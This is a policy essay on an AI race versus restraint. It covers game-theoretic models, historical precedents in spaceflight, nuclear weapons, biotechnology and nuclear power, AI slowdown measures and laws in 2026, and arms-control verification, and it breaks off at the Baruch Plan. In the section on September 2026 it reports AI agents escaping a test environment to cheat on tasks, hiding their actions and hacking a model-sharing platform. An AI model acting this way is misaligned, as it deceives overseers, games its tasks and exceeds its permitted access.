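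A pause is easier to keep when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. If that advantage falls to 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More technological uncertainty also helps, because sprinting is then less likely to decide who wins.

If these numbers were right, most governments should pause even if their rivals did not, since they would surely consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. But the model makes pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. A real moratorium would delay the benefits and might not remove the danger.

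The 15% figure is also a rough choice. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including the large one from 2023, but no survey measured how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. The same number determines how much faster a racing state goes. If the risk were 5%, the thresholds for equal states would be 2.9 and 5.2, so a mutual pause would be harder to keep but pausing alone would be easier to justify. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though anyone can check the formulas.

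### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs held by supporters of a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The paper argues that if both are true, a racing state faces three dangers.

When a state races to build superintelligence, rivals that expect to be at its mercy have a reason to attack before it finishes. If it does finish, it may lose control of the system. AI would have to improve extremely quickly to put one state far enough ahead to dominate its rivals, which would leave little time to learn how to control it, and losing control of a system that can defeat any army would be disastrous. If the state does keep control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over their own country, which could end democracy in the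 United States even if the American government had raced to protect it.

A state could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing. It could try to work in secret, but other states would probably notice the data centres. Its rivals might also choose not to attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

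Katzke and Futerman therefore expect informed states to prefer mutual restraint. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even poor verification might be enough. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each state, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

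The argument works only against people who believe in both a large winner's advantage and a serious danger of losing control. A government that thinks superintelligence would be decisive but easy to control can consistently want to race. It would expect more from winning than from mutual restraint, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Both governments would also need to see the danger, and it is unclear whether China's does. Abraham and colleagues similarly assume that both countries have the same view of the benefits and risks.

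Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state would race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. They reply that an agreement could also remove the danger from China, but this is true only if China would sign it and keep to it.

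In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much of an advantage the winner would have. They suggest that whoever has very advanced AI might dominate a rival with today's AI, but not one only a few steps behind. Rivals could stay close by training their own models on the leader's outputs or stealing its software. On a five-level security scale, people generally place AI companies at level two or three, while stopping a determined state would take level five. An intelligence explosion might produce a longer lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human ends up in control.

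They show the effect of their arguments in a series of tables. At first, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race. This alone leaves a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is still better whatever the rival does. Their doubts about a decisive advantage matter more, because they reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as each state gets if both hold back.

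This removes the reward for racing against a state that holds back, but a cautious government might still race, because it would lose nothing by racing if its rival held back and would gain if its rival raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need their argument that racing makes the other side more likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

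### Accidents in earlier races

In January 1967 a fire killed the American astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch-pad rehearsal for Apollo 1. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not pull it open against the pressure created by the fire.

Haste was partly to blame for the fire during Apollo 1's launch rehearsal. The spacecraft had arrived in Florida with more than a hundred planned engineering changes unfinished, and engineers ordered hundreds more there. But NASA might have made the same mistakes with more time. It had chosen pure oxygen years earlier because the gas made the cabin lighter and simpler, and had used it on every Mercury and Gemini flight without a fire. Managers didn't consider the rehearsal hazardous because the rocket held no fuel.

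Three months later Vladimir Komarov died on the Soviet Union's Soyuz 1. The case for blaming haste is stronger here. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, while the United States had flown ten crews in that time, and Soviet leaders wanted a success. None of the three uncrewed Soyuz tests had gone properly, and in one of them the rocket had blown up on the pad. Komarov's ship had serious problems in orbit, and its main parachute stuck in its container during the descent. More test flights would probably have exposed many of the ship's faults, though perhaps not the parachute fault, since the parachute had opened on the test capsule that returned in February.

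The Soviet Union took more risk when it was behind, as the subversion case predicts. It also launched Soyuz 1 three months after seeing the Americans lose a crew, which fits Tan's view that warnings do little to slow a race. But each country stopped flying crews after its own accident, the Soviet Union for 18 months and the United States for 21, and the United States still reached the Moon first. The developer of an uncontrolled superintelligence might not get the chance to recover as these space programmes did.

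Early plutonium production is a clearer example of how haste can weaken precautions. Nuclear fuel that has just left a reactor contains iodine-131, which can damage the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Letting the fuel cool for another 40 days before dissolving it would have eliminated about 97% of the iodine, but workers at Hanford shortened the wait in the rush to make bombs. By a later official estimate, the plants released more than half a million curies of iodine-131 in 1945 alone. Releases fell sharply over the next two years as workers let the fuel cool for longer. A later study of people who had lived nearby as children found no clear link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease.

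The Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals did worse, dumping radioactive waste between 1949 and 1951 into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. The worst dumping came after the first Soviet bomb test, when the country was no longer rushing to build that bomb but was still trying to catch up with the American stockpile.

Other nuclear incidents had little to do with speed. In May 1946, nine months after Japan surrendered, the physicist Louis Slotin received a fatal dose of radiation at Los Alamos when his screwdriver slipped while he was demonstrating an experiment with a plutonium core. In December 1949, Hanford deliberately released thousands of curies of iodine-131 to help the Air Force learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants.

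The Manhattan Project did take at least one danger to humanity seriously. Before the first test, its physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded it could not. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. But the calculation took only a few physicists and delayed nothing, while cooling the fuel at Hanford would have delayed every shipment. Racing is most likely to weaken precautions that take time, and nobody knows of a quick calculation that would show whether people could control a superintelligence.

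### What nobody can measure

Some of the quantities in these models are at least partly observable. Outsiders can estimate how many months one developer's released AI systems are behind another's, but they can't do this for secret systems. Companies know how much they earn from current AI, and an auditor could check how much computing power they use for safety.

Nobody has a good way to measure how much a developer gains by skipping precautions, and the size of that gain could determine which kind of game countries are playing. In the RAND example with *c* at 10, raising the slower country's chance of coming first from 0.3 to 0.4 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. No one can estimate that chance so precisely. The gain may also differ from one precaution to another, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, while delaying its release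 for months of testing helps competitors.

The winner's advantage depends on technology that doesn't exist and on how the winner would behave. Enmity exists only in the minds of leaders, who may hide or exaggerate it. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe come from surveys and scenarios, because no one has built a superintelligence. How bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing to a rival depends on values, so two governments could agree on every fact and still disagree about it.

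Governments can still influence some of these quantities without measuring them. If the leading countries promised to share the benefits of superintelligence, and each trusted the others to keep that promise, losing would be less frightening. The reward for racing would shrink in nearly all of these models, whatever the exact numbers.

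## How fear leads scientists, firms and governments to restrict a technology

Racing gives people reasons to drop precautions, but fear of a technology sometimes leads them to restrict it even when they could gain from it. Scientists often act first because they see a danger before anyone else does. Laws usually come later, once the public has seen harm or come to expect it.

### Szilárd's attempt to keep fission secret

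In February 1939, weeks after news of nuclear fission reached America, Leo Szilárd wrote to the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. He suggested that physicists keep any evidence that fission releases neutrons to themselves, so that Germany would not learn of it. If a uranium atom released neutrons when it split, those neutrons could split other atoms, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. In March, Joliot-Curie's group published its finding in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

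Szilárd and Enrico Fermi had just found the same thing at Columbia University in New York. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back their papers, and a colleague cabled Paris to ask the French group to do the same. Joliot-Curie answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported some of the results. In April his group published an estimate of three or four neutrons per fission, more than enough for a chain reaction, and the Columbia physicists then published too. Within days of the French estimate, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive.

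The plan failed because it needed every laboratory's consent, and physicists win credit by publishing first. Once one group had published, the others gained little by staying silent.

A second attempt to keep fission research out of print worked better. In June 1940 two physicists in California published the discovery of neptunium, a step on the way to plutonium, and British scientists protested. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Authors could keep their claim to a discovery by having the journal record the date they submitted the paper and publishing it after the war. By that summer Germany had occupied Paris, and Joliot-Curie's two main collaborators had fled to Britain.

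Fermi and Szilárd's finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor was among the results kept secret. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that it would not work, and the Germans relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Some historians doubt that publication would have changed this, since German army scientists suspected the impurities and thought purer graphite would cost too much. Secrecy also had a drawback, because the lack of publications alerted Georgy Flyorov in the Soviet Union.

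### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. After a cancer researcher warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, Berg put off the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a simple way to move genes into bacteria, so many laboratories could soon try similar experiments.

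In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write rules. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause.

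About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Some prominent biologists now wanted to drop the restrictions, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. On the third evening, lawyers explained how a laboratory might be liable for an accident, which seems to have made the scientists more willing to accept rules. They agreed to restart most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier experiments would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

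The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 that set four levels of laboratory security and banned the most dangerous experiments. It could enforce them by withdrawing grants. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, though most said they would comply. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, none of which passed.

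The NIH began loosening its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Nobody had fallen ill, and researchers had tested some of the original fears. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. Commercial competition had also made the guidelines harder to follow. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again.

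Pausing was easier for the Asilomar biologists than it would be for AI developers, though people who want an AI pause often cite their example. The biologists lost little by pausing for seven months, most of them depended on a few public funders, and they could test the danger on mice. Their pause was voluntary, however, and the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use the same techniques for weapons. The organisers at Asilomar had left biological weapons off the agenda.

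### Geoengineering and human challenge trials

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three studies by Jeffrey Heninger of technologies that people held back despite large potential benefits. One is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion.

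For decades climate scientists avoided the subject of solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, partly because they feared that a cheap remedy would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo with an essay in a climate journal, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than 20-fold. Experiments remained rare. In 2021 Harvard researchers wanted to test a balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. They called off the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and abandoned the project in 2024.

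As AI Impacts points out, opponents of geoengineering argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, but nobody can show this without experiments. A small group of scientists and activists therefore held back a technology that might be worth trillions. But the norm against developing it may not last if companies expect to profit. In 2025 a start-up called Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles and a way to spray them.

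The other medical case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such a trial needs far fewer people than an ordinary one and gives results sooner. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for Covid challenge trials in 2020, but the first trial began in 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that earlier trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. Its paper *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss from not running them earlier at 100,000 to a million lives and $1 trillion to $10 trillion, assuming that factories could also have started deliveries sooner.

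Ethics committees were mainly responsible for blocking these trials. The United States began requiring such committees in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left black men with syphilis untreated for 40 years to study the disease. People blame a committee if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it if it refuses and thousands of others die waiting for a vaccine. The committees had some good reasons for caution, since doctors had no reliable treatment for Covid in 2020 and tests on healthy young adults might not show how well a vaccine protects older people.

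AI Impacts acknowledges a serious doubt about all these cases, which is that the benefits to society were enormous but it is unclear who could have captured them. Pfizer would not have earned trillions by finishing a month earlier, and no country could have charged the others for a cooler planet. The gain that someone actually passed up might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so norms would have to overcome a stronger temptation.

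### Technologies that people abandoned

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives a longer list. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller's proposal for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

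Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that states did not build. They also tend to assume that any abandoned technology was useless. But Maas accepts that many decisions to abandon a technology were based on cost or doubts about whether it would work, and that the reasons can be hard to separate.

This objection applies to much of the list. President Kennedy cancelled the American nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961, after about 15 years of work at a cost of around $1 billion, when long-range missiles could already do its job. The Strategic Defense Initiative's X-ray laser, Excalibur, was far from working. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine, but a battery of the time stored a tiny fraction of the energy in a tank of petrol. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the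 best evidence for restraint, since other countries had proved that the bomb worked, but many of the governments that gave them up relied on an ally's protection instead.

Maas does not expect restraint with AI to be easy. States found it easier to drop a technology that took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, or that belonged to a single institution. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies are developing it.

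### How fear becomes law: nuclear power in the United States

Norms work best in small professions. Governments generally need laws to restrain companies with money at stake. Officials tend to respond with rules after an accident or a frightening prospect alarms people and some of them organise. These rules tend to raise costs until some projects are no longer profitable. This happened to nuclear power in the United States, though the federal government never banned it.

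People organised against nuclear power early. In 1964 a Californian utility abandoned plans for a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault, after residents campaigned against it. In 1971 a federal court ruled that regulators had to examine each plant's environmental effects properly, which gave opponents more chances to object. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led to new fire protection rules. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation and had no detectable effect on public health, but regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to plants across the country.

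In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office compared the actual costs of 75 American nuclear plants with their owners' estimates. The figures are in 2006 dollars and exclude interest.

| Construction began | Expected cost per kilowatt | Actual cost per kilowatt | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $612 | $1,279 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | $741 | $2,180 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | $829 | $2,889 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | $1,220 | $3,882 | 218% |
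| 1974–75 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | $1,630 | $4,377 | 169% |

Utilities ordered about 250 reactors in all and cancelled nearly half of them, including every one they ordered after 1973.

Safety rules clearly contributed. Engineers sometimes had to tear out finished work because a rule had changed during construction. When interest rates were 12%, a one-year delay to a plant that had already cost $2 billion added $240 million in interest. Opponents could also use a rule to block a plant. After Three Mile Island, plants needed an evacuation plan, and on Long Island the local county refused to help prepare one for the Shoreham plant. The utility had expected to spend about $75 million on Shoreham but spent nearly $6 billion. It never sold power commercially from the finished plant, and in 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to New York State for one dollar.

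But regulation only partly explains the fall in reactor orders and the rise in costs. Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975, years before Three Mile Island. The oil crisis had slowed the growth in demand for electricity from about 7% a year to less than half that, so utilities cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of those soft costs came from regulation, and some from poor management. France also regulated its reactors, but one state utility built them to a few standard designs, and costs rose much less.

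Safety oversight was one of several causes of the rise in American plant construction costs. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise to it, but the Congressional Budget Office's averages rose less than fourfold. Regulation seems to have made an already struggling industry much less attractive. It also had a lasting effect, because companies that built fewer plants had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

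The comparison between nuclear power and AI has limits. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant while its foundations are being laid, but they can't recognise a dangerous training run from outside the data centre. AI companies can also learn a great deal by using models internally, so a rule against selling a model might barely slow the development of the next one. Despite the restrictions on nuclear power, American plants still supply almost a fifth of the country's electricity. AI Impacts warns that restrictions this strong would not be enough if a single superintelligent system could threaten everyone.

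### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

AI had its own alarming incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI lost control of a group of AI agents. Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents broke out of a closed test environment to cheat on their tasks, hid what they were doing, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

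In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed slowing AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worried that AI had started to speed up its own development. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He now argued that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

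Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing, and AI shares fell when markets reopened.

Amodei proposed measures short of a halt. Each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

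Szilárd had to persuade laboratories in several countries, whereas four companies accounted for most of the leading AI models in 2026. Although there are fewer parties to persuade, Martin thinks the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Investors add to the pressure to keep racing, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above $1 trillion.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's criticism of the race but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning at the time. A slowdown that holds every company in its current place benefits the leader most. That is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, though it doesn't mean Amodei is insincere.

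### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if necessary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

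Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders could not easily verify the pause. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and be using its chips for later stages. Another replied that if so, an employee would probably reveal it.

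Even a genuine delay may change little. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers kept working during those weeks, so they could start the delayed training run with better methods.

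The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept applying it. A company normally uses a new model for AI research at once, so each wait would slow the research that leads to the next model. Lifland estimates that applying the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Both estimates depend on a model of events that have not happened, but the contrast with the two to three days is plausible, because a company can easily work around a pause in one activity if its other work continues.

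Anthropic may also influence its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also makes its rivals race faster by competing to build the most capable AI.

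### The request to pause cryptography research

Governments can also ask for restraint in private. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said they had promptly told the US government. They did not publish their methods.

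The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked the two companies to pause this research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the companies to stop, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Google had reported similar but lesser progress. The NSA disputes the reports of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so it is uncertain whether the request was made.

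If the reports are right, fear of a rival led to restraint here. American intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption, so they saw an advantage in not doing the research. Szilárd reasoned similarly about Germany, and the officials' reasoning has the same weakness. Two companies found such flaws separately, so a third laboratory abroad could find them too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country.

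VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". This vetting may be the strongest restriction on AI in the United States, but outsiders cannot tell what standard officials apply.

### Laws that require disclosure and audits

The main American AI safety laws come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for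 a first violation. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

Earlier versions of these laws were stricter. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included a similar ban. The governor signed the act only after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and lower the $10 million maximum fine for a first violation. Both states' final laws require companies to describe their precautions but don't specify how safe a model has to be.

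Companies fought the stricter versions partly by invoking the race with China, and President Trump used the same argument. In a December 2025 executive order, he described "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But the argument does not always succeed. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a multiyear block on state AI laws.

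The European Union has also postponed part of its AI Act, the duties for AI in "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for some uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards, but it also presented the amendment as a way to make European companies more competitive. The delay matters little for superintelligence, because the Act covers the most capable general models under separate rules, which the amendment left in place.

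### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord covers today's AI as well as anything more powerful, because an executive order of the same day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

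The companies promised internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that these promises are not legally binding, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making them so. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

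The accord was later given deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors.

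Audits can still be useful because a company has a reason to test properly if it knows an outsider will examine its tests, and because auditors could give a future regulator the evidence it needs for firmer rules. The NIH guidelines also started as conditions that the people bound by them had largely accepted, but the NIH could cut off a scientist's funding, and the accord contains no comparable penalty.

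### What the public wants

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults hold this view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in all of them more Americans were negative than positive about AI. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about it, according to a 32-country survey by the polling company Ipsos.

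These polls don't measure how much people would give up for slower progress. Nuclear power ran into trouble when residents organised against particular plants, and the same is happening to data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local campaigns, found that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025. The residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise. If they blocked enough projects, they could still slow the growth of computing power more than any safety law has, though companies could build elsewhere.

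### Whether any of these measures limits superintelligence

A measure could slow superintelligence by capping developers' computing power, stopping them from training or using a dangerous model, or making development too expensive, but most current measures do none of these.

| Measure | What it requires | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | None |
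| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments for the most capable general models | The Commission can order a model off the European market |
| White House accord | Safety teams, outside auditors | None |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days before a new model helps with capabilities research | Anthropic decides |
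| NSA review | Unknown | Reportedly used several times |

The European power covers only models that a company sells, so a developer could train a superintelligence and use it internally without offering it to anyone in Europe. The fines in the American laws are also too small to change the economics of AI development. A $1 million penalty is about 0.002% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data-centre campus, whereas nuclear regulation could add billions to the cost of one plant.

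Amodei's proposals for federal legislation would go further, letting the government block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that such a wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

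Amodei rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The fear of losing the race therefore limits the restrictions that even the most worried company head will propose. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that no domestic law could provide that much time without an agreement between the two countries.

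## How states agree to limit a technology

A government can slow its own companies, but it needs an agreement to slow a rival state. Rivals can keep an agreement if both prefer mutual restraint to a race, can detect cheating early enough to respond, and can tolerate the necessary inspections. The game-theoretic case for a moratorium suggests that states would prefer mutual restraint if they feared a catastrophe enough, but negotiators have often failed to agree on inspections.

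### Why arms control is rare

Military spending was about 2.2% of world output in 2016, and most rivals would be better off if they all spent less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the expectation of secret cheating doesn't explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, because with enough inspection each side could verify that the other was complying without having to trust it.

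Their model shows how much inspection an agreement needs. Suppose a state that has promised not to arm considers doing so secretly. In each period its effort succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. *S* is the most the other side could offer for keeping the deal, *G* is what the weapon would be worth to the cheat compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. Leaving out the small discount for later payoffs, an agreement can hold if

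[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is what the state risks losing, because the deal ends if its effort succeeds or if the other side catches it. The right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose, for example, that λ is 0.1, *S* is 20 and *k* is 1. The other side then has to detect 39% of failed attempts if the weapon's value, *G*, is 100, and 94% if *G* is 200. Above 210, no inspection is good enough. A decisive strategic advantage would make *G* very large, and so make a deal harder to keep. The danger of losing control has the opposite effect, because it lowers *G* and gives both sides more to gain from avoiding a race.

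More inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also help the inspecting state win a war. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn where its defences are weak. If they learn too much, their government may be tempted to break the deal and attack. Coe and Vaynman conclude that sometimes no level of inspection reassures one side without endangering the other.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors went to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. American intelligence did use the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Saddam's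 security services. Because inspectors never saw enough, other governments could not be sure that the weapons programmes had ended, and this uncertainty contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside, such as missile silos that showed up in satellite photographs.

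The theory fits these cases well, but inspection matters only once two governments want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about today's rivals, arguing that they are not seriously open to an agreement even in principle.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control began in 1946, when only the United States had them. In March a group of American advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, published a plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police national plants, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Under their plan any such national plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to determine its purpose.

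President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no country could veto. On 14 June he proposed a sequence of steps:

1. Countries would accept the new authority and let it survey their uranium.
2. The authority would take over mines and plants, and the United States would share its knowledge in stages.
3. Once the controls and penalties were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

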